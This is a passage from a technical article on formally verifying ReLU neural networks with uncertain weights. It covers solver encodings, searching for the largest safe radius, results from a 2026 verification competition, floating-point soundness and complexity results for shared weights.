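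The same stages work for a weight box, because weight elimination has already made the bounds on each pre-activation linear. A linear programme can give tighter bounds than interval propagation. For example, the original small network, with inputs from 0 to 1, could have an extra neuron that computes ReLU(y − 1.6) with an exact weight and bias. Interval propagation puts y between −1.21 and 2.31, so the new pre-activation lies between −2.81 and 0.71, and the neuron needs a 0/1 variable. A linear programme that maximises y under the constraints of the earlier layers gives 1.5, so the new pre-activation is at most −0.1 and the neuron is always inactive.

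### Three kinds of solver

Lechner and colleagues list three ways to solve the constraint system. These methods differ mainly in the kinds of input sets, output sets and radii they allow.

| Solver | Treatment of each ReLU | Inputs, outputs and radius | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILP | A 0/1 variable with bounds l and u | Linear X and U, bounded X, finite radius | Best of the three |
| Reluplex | Built into the algorithm | X and the radius may be unbounded | Generally worse than MILP |
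| Nonlinear SMT | A real variable d with d(d − 1) = 0 | X and U may be nonlinear | Worse than MILP |

MILP needs a bounded input set and a finite radius because otherwise some neurons would have no finite l and u. Reluplex does not need these bounds. It extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear constraints. It starts from values that satisfy the linear constraints but may violate some ReLU equations, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only if repairs to that neuron keep failing.

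An unbounded input set can be useful, for example when a sensor reading has no natural maximum. An infinite radius is less useful here. If the output biases can take any value, the family contains a network that produces any given output, so the family is unsafe whenever X and U are nonempty.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) methods combine logical search with a solver for some branch of mathematics, in this case nonlinear arithmetic over the real numbers. The equation d(d − 1) = 0 has only the solutions 0 and 1, so d can serve as a whole-number variable. Lechner and colleagues suggest the solver dReal. When dReal returns "unsatisfiable", it has proved that the constraints have no solution. Its other result means only that they have a solution when loosened by a small amount δ, so dReal may raise a false alarm when the family of networks is only just safe.

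Nonlinear sets do not always require a nonlinear solver. If X is a disc, one can enclose it in a polygon with many sides and use MILP instead. A proof for the polygon also holds for the disc, and the only drawback is a possible false alarm from an input inside the polygon but outside the disc. Lechner and colleagues avoided the issue in their experiments by choosing systems with piecewise linear behaviour, so they could use the MILP solver Gurobi throughout. Their networks had a single hidden layer of 16 neurons, which is too small to show how well the method would work on a large one.

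All three kinds of solver can maximise a quantity as well as test a threshold. Maximising y in the small network gives 1.5, which shows whether y can reach any given threshold, and by what margin. A MILP solver also keeps an upper bound on the maximum while it runs, so someone who only needs to rule out outputs of 1.6 can stop it as soon as this bound drops below 1.6.

### Finding the largest safe radius

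So far the radius ε has been given, but an engineer may want to know how much error a network can tolerate, for instance to decide how precisely to program an analog chip. Each query needs a fixed radius, so the engineer has to search over radii for the smallest one that permits an unsafe output. Making ε an unknown would multiply it by the unknown activations in the slack, which would bring back products of unknowns.

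Lechner and colleagues start with a small radius and increase it until they can no longer prove safety or run out of time. This suits their main application, a controller that acts repeatedly on a changing system, because each proof there needs a learned certificate and the next attempt can start from the one learned at the last successful radius.

For a single network, bisection is usually faster. If ε is smaller than ε′, the box of radius ε′ contains every network in the box of radius ε, so if the smaller box contains an unsafe network, the larger one does too. The answer therefore changes from safe to unsafe at a single radius, and each query at the midpoint of the interval containing that radius halves the interval.

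In the small network with the threshold of 1.6, the answer changes from safe to unsafe at the radius of 0.12 found earlier. Someone who did not know this value could search for it between 0, which is safe, and 0.2, which is not, by testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time. The first midpoint, 0.1, is safe, the next two, 0.15 and 0.125, are unsafe, and the fourth, 0.1125, is safe. After these four queries the limit lies between 0.1125 and 0.125, and ten more would make this range about a thousand times narrower.

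An unsafe answer can speed up the search further. Suppose the solver returns an unsafe network at radius 0.15, but none of its weights is more than 0.13 from its nominal value. This network also belongs to the box of radius 0.13, so the upper end of the range can drop to 0.13. The solver can also reuse the values of l and u from one radius at any smaller radius, since they remain valid there.

A timeout does not show that a radius is unsafe, but the search may have to treat that radius as the upper end of its range to continue. The final result is then the largest radius proved safe, and the true limit may be higher. Timeouts are most likely near the limit, because rough bounds are often enough for a proof well below it, and an unsafe member is often easy to find well above it.

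If the weights have different radii, one can multiply all the radii by the same factor and search over that factor, since the boxes stay nested. If the shape of the box can also change, there is no single largest box. For example, a network may tolerate large errors in its first layer or in its last layer, but not in both.

### Counting the unknowns in a digit classifier

A classifier of handwritten digits might take images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and ten outputs. The first layer would then have 78,400 weights and 100 biases, the second 10,000 and 100, and the last 1,000 and 10. If all 89,610 parameters were unknowns, the constraints would contain 89,400 products of a weight and an incoming value.

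Weight elimination removes all 89,610 weight unknowns. It leaves 1,194 ordinary unknowns (784 inputs, 200 pre-activations, 200 activations and ten outputs) and at most 200 variables that must be 0 or 1. Raw pixel brightnesses lie between 0 and 1, so the inputs need no sign variables. If the developer has subtracted the average brightness from every pixel, each pixel that could be either positive or negative adds one more 0/1 variable. In the worst case this adds 784, for a total of 984. Replacing |x| in the slack with its largest value in X avoids these extra variables. This is still sound, and it adds little looseness if the input varies only a little around zero.

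An ordinary check of perturbed inputs on this network has very similar constraints. For the weight box, each pre-activation is z = z⁰ + e, where z⁰ is defined as before and the deviation e lies between −s and s, with s being the slack. With a single radius, each layer needs only one s.

| | Perturbed inputs, fixed weights | Weight box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unknowns | 1,194 | 1,194, plus 210 deviations and 3 slacks |
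| 0/1 variables for ReLUs | At most 200 | At most 200 |
| 0/1 variables for input signs | None | One for each input of unknown sign |
| Links between layers | 210 equations | The same 210 equations with a deviation added to each, and 420 limits on the deviations |

The weight-box check is likely to need more computation than the input check, even though the two look similar in the table. The 200 is only an upper limit on the number of neurons whose sign is undecided, and the actual number is likely to be higher for the weight box, because each neuron's own weights add to the uncertainty passed on by earlier layers. In an input check, that passed-on uncertainty is the only kind.

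For example, consider a neuron in the second hidden layer with a nominal pre-activation of 1.2 and 100 incoming activations, none of them above 1. Each activation can vary by 0.05 in either direction, and each nominal weight has size 0.1. With fixed weights, interval propagation lets the pre-activation vary by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, so it stays between 0.7 and 1.7 and the neuron is always active. If the weights and bias can also vary by 0.01, the pre-activation can move by up to another 0.01 × 101 = 1.01 in either direction. The interval becomes −0.31 to 2.71, which includes zero, so the neuron now needs a 0/1 variable. It also passes a wider interval to the next layer, where the varying weights widen the intervals further.

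Li and Nguyen of George Mason University have used this effect to make test problems for verifiers. Their program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but fewer of its neurons have a fixed sign, which makes the same property harder to prove.

One advantage of weight uncertainty is that the intervals for the first hidden layer are exact when the input is fixed, as in the loan applicant example. Each neuron has its own weights, so the pre-activations vary independently and every combination of values within their intervals is possible. In an input check, the first-layer neurons all depend on the same varying input, so interval propagation already allows impossible combinations there. Lechner and colleagues did not time the two kinds of check on the same network, so it is unclear how much slower checking a weight box is in practice.

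### Turning one kind of check into the other

Any check over a box of inputs is a special case of a weight-box check. Suppose input k can lie anywhere between mₖ − δₖ and mₖ + δₖ. We put an extra layer in front of the network, with one neuron for each input. The layer's weights are fixed at zero, so the actual input has no effect, and the bias of neuron k can lie anywhere between 0 and 2δₖ. The neuron's activation can then be any number in this range, and adding mₖ − δₖ gives every permitted value of input k. The original first layer can do this addition if we add the constant W₁(m − δ) to its biases. All other parameters have radius zero.

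On a single fixed input, the new family produces exactly the outputs that the original network produces over the whole input box. A verifier for weight boxes with individual radii could therefore also verify a network over an input box, so verifying such weight boxes is in general at least as hard. One of Wurm's constructions similarly fixes its single input at 1 and lets only the parameters vary.

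The extra layer is necessary for an exact match. It would be simpler to fix the input at the centre of its box and put the uncertainty into the biases of the existing first layer, but this would allow outputs that the real network can't produce. In the nominal small network, x would be fixed at 0.5 and the two biases would vary by 1 and 0.5. The first neuron could then have a pre-activation of 2 while the second has 0, giving an output of 2. The real network never outputs more than 1, because both neurons receive the same x.

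The reverse translation does not work with standard tools. A deviation e can't be treated as an additional input to the nominal network, connected directly to its neuron, because an input box needs a fixed range for each input and the range of e depends on the activations through the slack s. Writing e = ts, as in the earlier proof, and making t the input would give a fixed range, since t always lies between −1 and 1. But the network would then have to multiply t by a sum of activations. A ReLU network with fixed weights can't do this exactly, because its output is a piecewise linear function of its inputs and a product of two varying quantities is not.

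A standard tool still works if each slack is replaced with the largest value it could have. In the small network with radius 0.1, the slack in the first layer is 0.1x, which is at most 0.1. The output neuron's slack is 0.1(h₁ + h₂), which the intervals for h₁ and h₂ limit to 0.1 × (2.1 + 1.1) = 0.32. An ordinary input check with these three extra inputs gives a maximum output of 2.1 − 0.9 + 0.32 = 1.52. This is above the true maximum of 1.5, but it still proves that no network in the family outputs 1.6 or more.

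The approximation is quite good for a network this small, certifying a radius of up to about 0.115 instead of 0.12. It is less accurate when the activations are small. At x = 0, every network in the family outputs exactly 0, but the enlarged input check allows an output of 0.42. In a deep network, the limits on the slack would come from intervals that are already loose, so the error would grow with each layer.

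The file formats also make it hard to specify weights that vary. Most tools read a network from a file in the ONNX format and a property from a second file in the VNN-LIB language. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB relies on ONNX models defined outside the language (Daggitt, 2026, *VNN-LIB 2.0*), so a property file can constrain a network's inputs and outputs but not its weights, which are constants in the ONNX file. A user could rebuild the network so that its weights are inputs, but this would bring back all 89,400 products in the digit classifier.

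Version 2.0 allows nonlinear operations and queries that refer to several networks. Such queries are useful for comparing a network with one rounded or retrained copy, but a weight box contains infinitely many copies. For now, the most direct way to check a weight box exactly is to give the linear system to a general MILP solver, as Lechner and colleagues did. However, this loses most of the engineering that has gone into specialised verifiers.

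### What current tools can handle

That engineering has made input checks possible on much larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 2026 round of this annual contest had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It uses graphics cards to compute linear bounds, and when the bounds are not good enough, it splits neurons into cases. It uses a MILP formulation only for smaller networks.

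| Benchmark | Parameters in the largest network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, small images | 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, image classification | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

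The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the contest was fully solved, while a network about 1,800 times smaller was not. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems vary only one pixel, and a small disturbance leaves most neurons with a fixed sign. The vision transformers contain operations harder to bound than ReLU, and their benchmark leaves out problems that a simple method can already prove.

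The ACAS Xu row shows how much the tools have improved. When researchers first checked the properties in this benchmark, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2020, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tried a full ACAS Xu network that Gurobi could not handle, although they were asking for its exact output range, not testing a fixed property. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

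Some problems remain hard, even for modest networks. One benchmark uses six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained to be easy to certify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Across all six networks, 5% of the runs timed out, and for the worst network 14.33% did. He then selected 60 of these problems for the contest, deliberately including many slow ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38, and the third-best tool on this benchmark solved 20.

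None of this progress has been measured on networks with uncertain weights. Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of the 30 benchmarks, and all 23 fix the weights and vary the input. They had not yet received descriptions of the other seven, so an exception is possible, but nothing in the results suggests that any of them uses a weight box.

At least one of the competing tools, *NNV3*, could take part in such a benchmark, because it supports weights that vary within intervals in fully connected and two-dimensional convolutional layers. It represents a layer's possible values as a geometric object called a star set. The result for the perturbed layer is exact if only that layer varies and the input is fixed, and a sound over-approximation if several layers vary. Its developers name the width and number of perturbed layers as the main limits on its scale, because both increase the size of the linear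 programmes it has to solve for later layers.

Other tools may soon catch up. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second in the contest. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. If a small team can build a competitive input verifier this quickly, the lack of a good one for weight boxes is probably due more to low demand than to the difficulty of programming it.

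### What a certificate covers

A certificate from an input check no longer applies after even a slight change to the weights. A certificate for a weight box implies the input certificate for the same X and U, because the box contains the nominal network.

The weight-box proof treats each run separately, so it still holds when the weights change between runs, as they do slightly on analog chips because of read noise. The proof also covers a bounded error in a neuron's sum if the interval for its bias is wide enough to contain the error. Neither certificate covers inputs outside X or dangers that U does not describe. The weight-box certificate also does not cover weights outside their intervals or faults that corrupt an activation after the ReLU.

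Both proofs concern a network that computes with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation. The order of additions can therefore matter. In double precision, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one digit too many.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that an attacker can exploit this. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in a particular computing environment. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the outputs of these networks as deployed. Using more precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because it would still analyse the network computed with real numbers instead of the one that runs on the machine. They add that fixed-point arithmetic,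 which uses a constant number of digits after the point, can have bounded rounding errors and so may allow proofs about the deployed network. *NNV3* does not yet model fixed-point arithmetic.

Weight boxes partly solve this problem. A standard result in numerical analysis is that a sum of products computed in floating point equals the exact sum for slightly different weights. For a neuron with n inputs and a bias, each weight changes by a fraction of at most about (n + 1)η, where η is the largest relative error of a single rounding. This holds for any order of addition, as long as no number becomes too large or too small to represent. In single precision η is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so for a neuron with 784 inputs the change is at most about 0.005% of each weight. Applying the ReLU adds no rounding error.

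Every floating-point run of the network is therefore an exact run of some network with slightly different weights. If each radius includes an allowance for this difference, in addition to any hardware error, a proof for the box also covers the rounded computation. The allowance must be proportional to the size of the weight, so each weight needs its own radius. It must also be larger on hardware that rounds more coarsely. This approach doesn't cover faster methods of matrix multiplication that rearrange the products themselves.

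Letting the weights vary should work against networks like those of Szász and colleagues when they rely on very large weights that cancel. For a weight of 2⁵³, even a tiny relative allowance is larger than 1, so the box of allowed weights would contain networks with the hidden behaviour, and a sound verifier would not certify the box. To defend against their own attack, Zombori and colleagues similarly suggest adding a very small perturbation to the weights before verification.

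The verifier also rounds its calculations. Zombori and colleagues constructed networks for which MIPVerify reported that no counterexample existed, although one did. In the simplest version, this happened with all three MILP solvers they tried, at every setting. A wider weight box therefore does not guarantee a correct result, because the solver can still make a mistake while checking it. Some verifiers account for floating-point rounding, including PyRAT when it runs on ordinary processors, according to its developers. With a MILP solver, one can at least widen the bounds slightly and lower the danger threshold, for example from 1.6 to 1.59, so that a small numerical error is less likely to hide a real solution.

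The contest's organisers tightened their rules on counterexamples in 2026. In earlier years they allowed a counterexample to miss the stated constraints by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another reported a counterexample just outside the permitted input range, and both answers could count as correct. Now the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers check the output by running the network in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the unsafe region by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot count as evidence that another tool's proof was wrong.

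Anyone can check an unsafe answer for a weight box in the same way, after confirming that rounding has not pushed any of the returned weights outside its interval. A safe answer is harder to check because it comes with no counterexample to run. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the main track, and NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require each tool that finds the constraints unsatisfiable to output a proof that a separate, simpler program could check.

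## How hard the problem is, and why shared weights change it

Even the best verifiers time out on some fairly small networks. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the worst-case work of solving them grows with their size, helps explain why. For ReLU networks that use each weight only once, verification with varying weights is in the same class as an ordinary input check. When a network uses one weight in several places, verification moves to a class that is probably harder, and weight elimination can raise false alarms.

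### NP, co-NP and ∃ℝ

A decision problem is a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as "does this network have an unsafe input?". The class P contains the decision problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. Deciding whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution is in P.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3SAT. Its input is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. A computer can check such a choice quickly, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. 3SAT is NP-complete, which means it is in NP and every other problem in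 NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them.

If deciding whether a network has an unsafe input is in NP, then deciding whether the network is safe is in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. A single unsafe input is enough to refute safety, but a proof of safety may have to be very long.

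The third class, ∃ℝ, contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It includes all of NP, since the equation d(d − 1) = 0 forces a real variable d to be 0 or 1. A solution to such a system may have no short description. The solutions of w² = 2 are irrational, and a short system that starts with 2 and squares it 30 times produces a number with more than 300 million digits. A written-out solution is therefore not a usable certificate in general. Most researchers believe that ∃ℝ is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

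### Fixed weights

Finding an unsafe input for a ReLU network with fixed weights is NP-complete. Katz, Barrett and colleagues first claimed this in *Reluplex* (2017). Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). The repairs matter here because the same gap appears in later work on varying weights.

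Katz and colleagues used an unsafe input as the certificate, which one can check by running the network. The first gap was that an input is a list of real numbers, and they did not show that some unsafe input can be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active. Once the list is fixed, each ReLU equation becomes linear, so linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any input fits the list and produces an unsafe output. Verification is therefore also in P for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, because one can try every list.

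The other half of the proof translates 3SAT into a network. If the inputs are 0 or 1, then 1 − x computes "not x", and 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding up the clause values gives the number of satisfied clauses, and an output is "unsafe" if it equals the total number of clauses.

The difficulty is that inputs can also be fractions. Katz and colleagues added a small circuit to each input that was supposed to detect this, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε, with the requirement that its output lie between 0 and ε. Unfortunately every x between 0 and 1 passes this test. Sälzer and Lange replaced the circuit with

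ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is the distance from x to ½, minus ½. It is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

They also proved that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Their longer paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the proof that the problem is in NP to every piecewise linear activation function.

The best tools solve most of the annual contest's problems, even though these belong to an NP-complete family. NP-completeness makes it very unlikely that any tool will be fast on all networks, but it doesn't imply that a typical network is hard to verify.

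### One weight read twice

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight w and then multiplies the result by the same w, so an input of 1 gives an output of w². If w can vary between 1.3 and 1.5 and an output of exactly 2 is unsafe, the only unsafe network has w = √2, which is irrational. If the two multiplications had separate weights, 1.4 and 10/7 would give an unsafe network that could be written down in a few characters.

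Wurm proves that this kind of reuse changes the problem's complexity. When the weights can vary and the same weight may appear on two edges, finding an unsafe member is ∃ℝ-complete, even if every node is an identity node, which passes on its pre-activation unchanged. With fixed weights, a network of identity nodes is a linear function, and verifying it is in P.

The proof starts from a problem that Abrahamsen, Miltzow and Seiferth had already shown to be ∃ℝ-complete. It has variables confined to given intervals between ½ and 2, and constraints of only two forms, a + b = c and a × b = 1. These two forms are more powerful than they look. For example,

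1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x),

so reciprocals and sums are enough to compute x² + x, and from that x². Squares then give products, since 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y². With some scaling to keep the values in range, one can build any polynomial this way.

Wurm turns each such problem into a network whose only input is fixed at 1. Each variable a becomes a weight with the same interval, on an edge from the input to a node v_a. Since the input is 1, the value of v_a equals the weight. A constraint a + b = c needs no new weights, because the unsafe set can include the condition v_a + v_b = v_c.

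The constraint a × b = 1 uses weight sharing. Its one new weight, q, has the same interval as b and appears on two edges of the network.

| Node | Edge | Value | Requirement in the unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | From the input, with weight q | q | o = v_b |
| m | From v_a, with weight q | q × v_a | m = 1 |

The first requirement forces q to equal b, so the second becomes b × a = 1. An unsafe member therefore exists exactly when the original constraints have a solution.

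If a and b both lie between 0.8 and 1.25, then a = 0.8 forces b to be 1.25 because the two edges share the weight q. With separate weights, the edge into m could use 1.25 while the edge into o used 0.9. Then a = 0.8 and b = 0.9 would meet both requirements, although their product is 0.72.

Tighter tolerances do not make the problem easier, since for a network with P weights the theorem still holds if every radius is at most 1/P, 1/P², or any other fixed power of 1/P. Every value in the construction is positive, so replacing the identity nodes with ReLUs changes nothing. Wurm concludes that the difficulty of checking inputs depends on the activation function, while the difficulty of checking weights comes from multiplying one unknown by another.

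Wurm concludes from this that, unless ∃ℝ equals NP, every exact MILP encoding of polynomial size must fail, not only the direct one that adds the weights as variables. This is compatible with Theorem 1 of Lechner and colleagues, which gives such an encoding for a weight box, because Theorem 1 needs a network that uses each weight once. Wurm's proof does not cover such networks, and Wurm lists their complexity as the first open problem.

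### Each weight used once

Weight elimination answers that open problem. None of the papers discussed here states the result in full, but it can be deduced from them in a few steps, as follows.

Suppose a ReLU network uses each weight once, and the constraints on its inputs and unsafe outputs are linear. The certificate specifies which ReLUs are active and the sign of each input that could be positive or negative. This makes every ReLU equation linear, and the slack as well, because each |x| becomes either x or −x. The result is a linear programme of about the same size as the network, solvable in polynomial time. If it has a solution, the family has an unsafe member by Theorem 1. Conversely, if the family has an unsafe member, some certificate gives a programme with a solution.

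Deciding whether an unsafe member exists is therefore in NP. It is also NP-complete, because setting every radius to zero gives the ordinary input check, which is already NP-hard. If an unsafe member exists, there is one whose weights are fractions of moderate length, because the linear programme has a solution made of such fractions and the formula for recovering the weights from it uses only arithmetic.

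The same argument works for identity nodes, except that the certificate must give the sign of each value that is multiplied by an uncertain weight, because these values can be negative in every layer.

These guesses of signs are sometimes unavoidable. A simple example comes from the partition problem, which asks whether one can split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. It is NP-complete. For the list 3, 5, 8, use a network with three inputs between −1 and 1 and these outputs:

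oₖ = wₖxₖ for k = 1, 2, 3,  and  s = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃.

Each wₖ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the weights 3, 5 and 8 are exact. Call an output unsafe if every oₖ is 1 and s is 0. Since neither wₖ nor xₖ exceeds 1 in size, oₖ can equal 1 only if xₖ is 1 or −1. Then s = 0 means that the numbers with a plus sign and those with a minus sign have equal sums. The input x = (1, 1, −1) meets this condition because 3 + 5 = 8. The same construction works for any list, so the problem is also NP-complete for identity nodes when the network uses each weight once.

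| Nodes | Weights | Finding an unsafe run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Fixed | In P | Wurm |
| ReLU | Fixed | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| Identity or ReLU | Varying, each used once | NP-complete | Deduction above |
| Identity or ReLU | Varying, some used twice | ∃ℝ-complete | Wurm |

If all the signs are known in advance, identity nodes need no guesses, and a single linear programme gives the answer. All the values in Wurm's construction are positive, so the problem would be in P if each edge had its own weight, and weight sharing alone raises the complexity from P to ∃ℝ.

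Wurm came close to this answer. He remarks that a network without shared weights seems to express interval constraints instead of products, and asks for either a hardness proof or an upper bound. He does not cite Lechner and colleagues or Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, who had already eliminated the weights.

Some of Wurm's practical advice is therefore too pessimistic. A MILP solver can exactly check a fully connected network on an analog chip with one device per weight, because the network uses each weight once. The paper describes analog chips, where every weight has a small tolerance, as exactly the setting of the theorem and beyond current complete verifiers. That pessimism is justified for networks that share weights. It is also justified when the permitted weights form a more complicated region than a box, since general linear constraints can require two weights to be equal.

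The deduction also settles part of Wurm's second open problem, the case of one uncertain weight. If a ReLU network uses that weight once, finding an unsafe member is NP-complete. With identity nodes, the problem is in P, because only one sign is unknown and one can try both. Wurm's question remains open for a single weight used in many places, such as one entry of a convolution filter. The paper treats every value in the network as linear in that weight, but this fails when successive layers use the weight, which produces powers such as w².

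### An earlier result about explanations

Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) had already proved a special case in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*. They consider a fixed input, such as the changed loan application from the earlier example, and a model whose weights can each move by up to δ. Their first theorem is that it is NP-complete to decide whether the permitted models disagree about this input, with one scoring it below a threshold and another at or above it.

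The argument by Marzari and colleagues that the problem is in NP has the same gap that Sälzer and Lange found in the proof by Katz and colleagues. The certificate is two sets of weights, which one checks by running both models, but Marzari and colleagues do not show that weights with reasonably few digits are enough. Weight elimination closes the gap for ReLU networks, because if the linear programmes above have a solution, they have one with reasonably few digits. The argument needs two of these programmes, one for each side of the threshold.

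The proof of hardness also starts from 3SAT, but represents the true/false variables with weights instead of inputs. For each variable, the input passes through a weight that can be as large as δ and then through one that can be as large as 1/δ, so the result can be anything from 0 to 1. Another circuit checks that it is exactly 0 or 1. All the other weights, including those in the circuits that evaluate the formula, vary by the same δ, which complicates the proof. Marzari and colleagues show that, for δ below 2/25, a satisfied clause still gives a clearly higher value than an unsatisfied one.

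If each weight may have its own radius, the earlier translation of an input box into a weight box gives a shorter proof, because the hardness of the ordinary input check carries over directly. The longer proof shows that the problem remains hard even when every weight has the same radius, which is how people usually define the box.

Marzari and colleagues conclude that exact methods will not scale, so they use sampling, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Sampling is a reasonable choice for large models, but NP-completeness alone is a weak argument for it, because input checks are also NP-complete and exact tools now solve many of them for networks with millions of parameters.

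### False alarms from shared weights

A very small network shows what weight elimination does to a shared weight. Its input is 1, both hidden neurons multiply the input by the same weight w, and the output is the first neuron minus the second:

y = w·1 − w·1.

The output y is 0 for every w. If w can vary between 0.9 and 1.1, weight elimination replaces it with separate bounds on each neuron, 0.9 ≤ h₁ ≤ 1.1 and 0.9 ≤ h₂ ≤ 1.1, which allow y to be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. If any output of 0.15 or more is dangerous, a solver may return h₁ = 1.1 and h₂ = 0.95. This solution requires w = 1.1 for the first neuron and w = 0.95 for the second, which no network in the family allows because both neurons share the same w.

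So with shared weights the method remains sound but is no longer complete.

Treating each use of a shared weight as a separate weight loosens the bounds, and so can cause false alarms, only when the worst case would need the weight to be high in one place and low in another. For example, if a network multiplies an input of 1 by the same w ten times, and w can be at most 1.1, its largest output is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59. Ten separate weights with the same bounds give the same maximum, because each would also be set to 1.1.

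An engineer can often tell the two cases apart by recovering a value of the weight for each place where the network uses it. If the values agree, the unsafe member is real. If they differ, the engineer can still run the network with their average, or with each value in turn. An unsafe output confirms the alarm, but a safe one doesn't rule out an unsafe member with other weights.

Some shared weights don't need to be eliminated. In the example above, the inputs to the hidden neurons are constants, so w·1 is already linear and w can stay in the constraints as an unknown. The solver then finds that y is always 0. Shared weights in the first layer of an image classifier can also stay as unknowns when the image is fixed. The difficulty begins when a shared weight multiplies unknown values.

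In that case one can split the interval. If w lies either between 0.9 and 1.0 or between 1.0 and 1.1, each half allows y to range only from −0.1 to 0.1, which rules out 0.15. A MILP solver can do the splitting itself if we write

w = 0.9 + 0.1d + r,

where d is 0 or 1 and r lies between 0 and 0.1. The product of d and a bounded activation can be expressed exactly with linear inequalities. Weight elimination then has to deal only with r, whose interval is half as wide. Each further binary digit halves the looseness again.

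This doesn't contradict Wurm's theorem, because some looseness always remains. In the theorem's hard cases, exact equalities such as m = 1 define the unsafe sets, so even the smallest error can make the answer wrong. If an unsafe member stays unsafe when its output changes slightly, we can round its weights to a moderate number of digits without making it safe, so a short certificate exists again. In engineering, where the difference between outputs of 1.6 and 1.5999999 is negligible, the gap between NP and ∃ℝ may matter less than the number of extra variables. A convolution layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights, so even one binary digit per weight would add 36,864 binary variables. Each digit also needs another variable for every activation that its weight multiplies.

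### Where networks share weights

Convolutions are the most common case of weight sharing. A 3 × 3 filter moving over an image of 28 × 28 pixels uses the same nine weights at each of 676 positions. After weight elimination, each position can in effect have its own filter. Suppose all the pixels are 1 and the next layer subtracts neighbouring values to detect edges. In the real network, these differences are all zero, whatever the filter is. With a radius of 0.01 and exact biases, the constraints left after elimination let each value move by 0.09 in either direction, so neighbours can differ by up to 0.18, for the same reason as in the two-neuron example.

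Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, so the output can contain high powers of a weight. Transformers apply the same matrices to every token, and they also multiply activations by each other, which neither the MILP encoding nor Theorem 1 covers.

A property that compares two inputs creates shared weights even in a fully connected network. For example, a regulator may require that a credit score never fall when income rises. To check this, one writes down two copies of the network with the same weights, one for each income. Wurm classifies several such properties, and for fixed weights they are all in co-NP, no harder than an ordinary safety check. With a weight box, each uncertain weight appears in both copies.

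For example, with a radius of 0.1, each member of the small network family from the earlier sections multiplies its input by some number between 0.5 and 1.5, so its output always rises with the input. After weight elimination, the first copy can output up to 0.75 at x = 0.5, while the second can output as little as 0.3 at x = 0.6. The solver therefore reports that the output can fall, but only because it has given the two copies different weights.

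Whether this is a false alarm depends on the hardware. A digital chip with one faulty weight uses the same wrong value for both inputs, so the alarm is false. On an analog chip, read noise can give the two runs different weights, so the output can fall, and it is correct to treat the two copies as independent. Similarly, if a chip stores a separate copy of a filter for each position, each copy has its own programming error, so the copies no longer share the same weights.

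The problem does not arise in another common comparison, which checks whether a faulty network ever gives a different answer from the nominal one. This check also uses two copies of the network, but the nominal copy has constant weights, so each uncertain weight appears only once and weight elimination is exact.

### Random noise on the weights

All of these results concern the worst case, so hard networks could still be rare. They might depend on weights that cancel exactly, in which case a little noise would make them easy to verify. Similarly, the simplex algorithm for linear programmes can take exponential time on specially built problems, but runs in polynomial time on average once small random errors are added to them.

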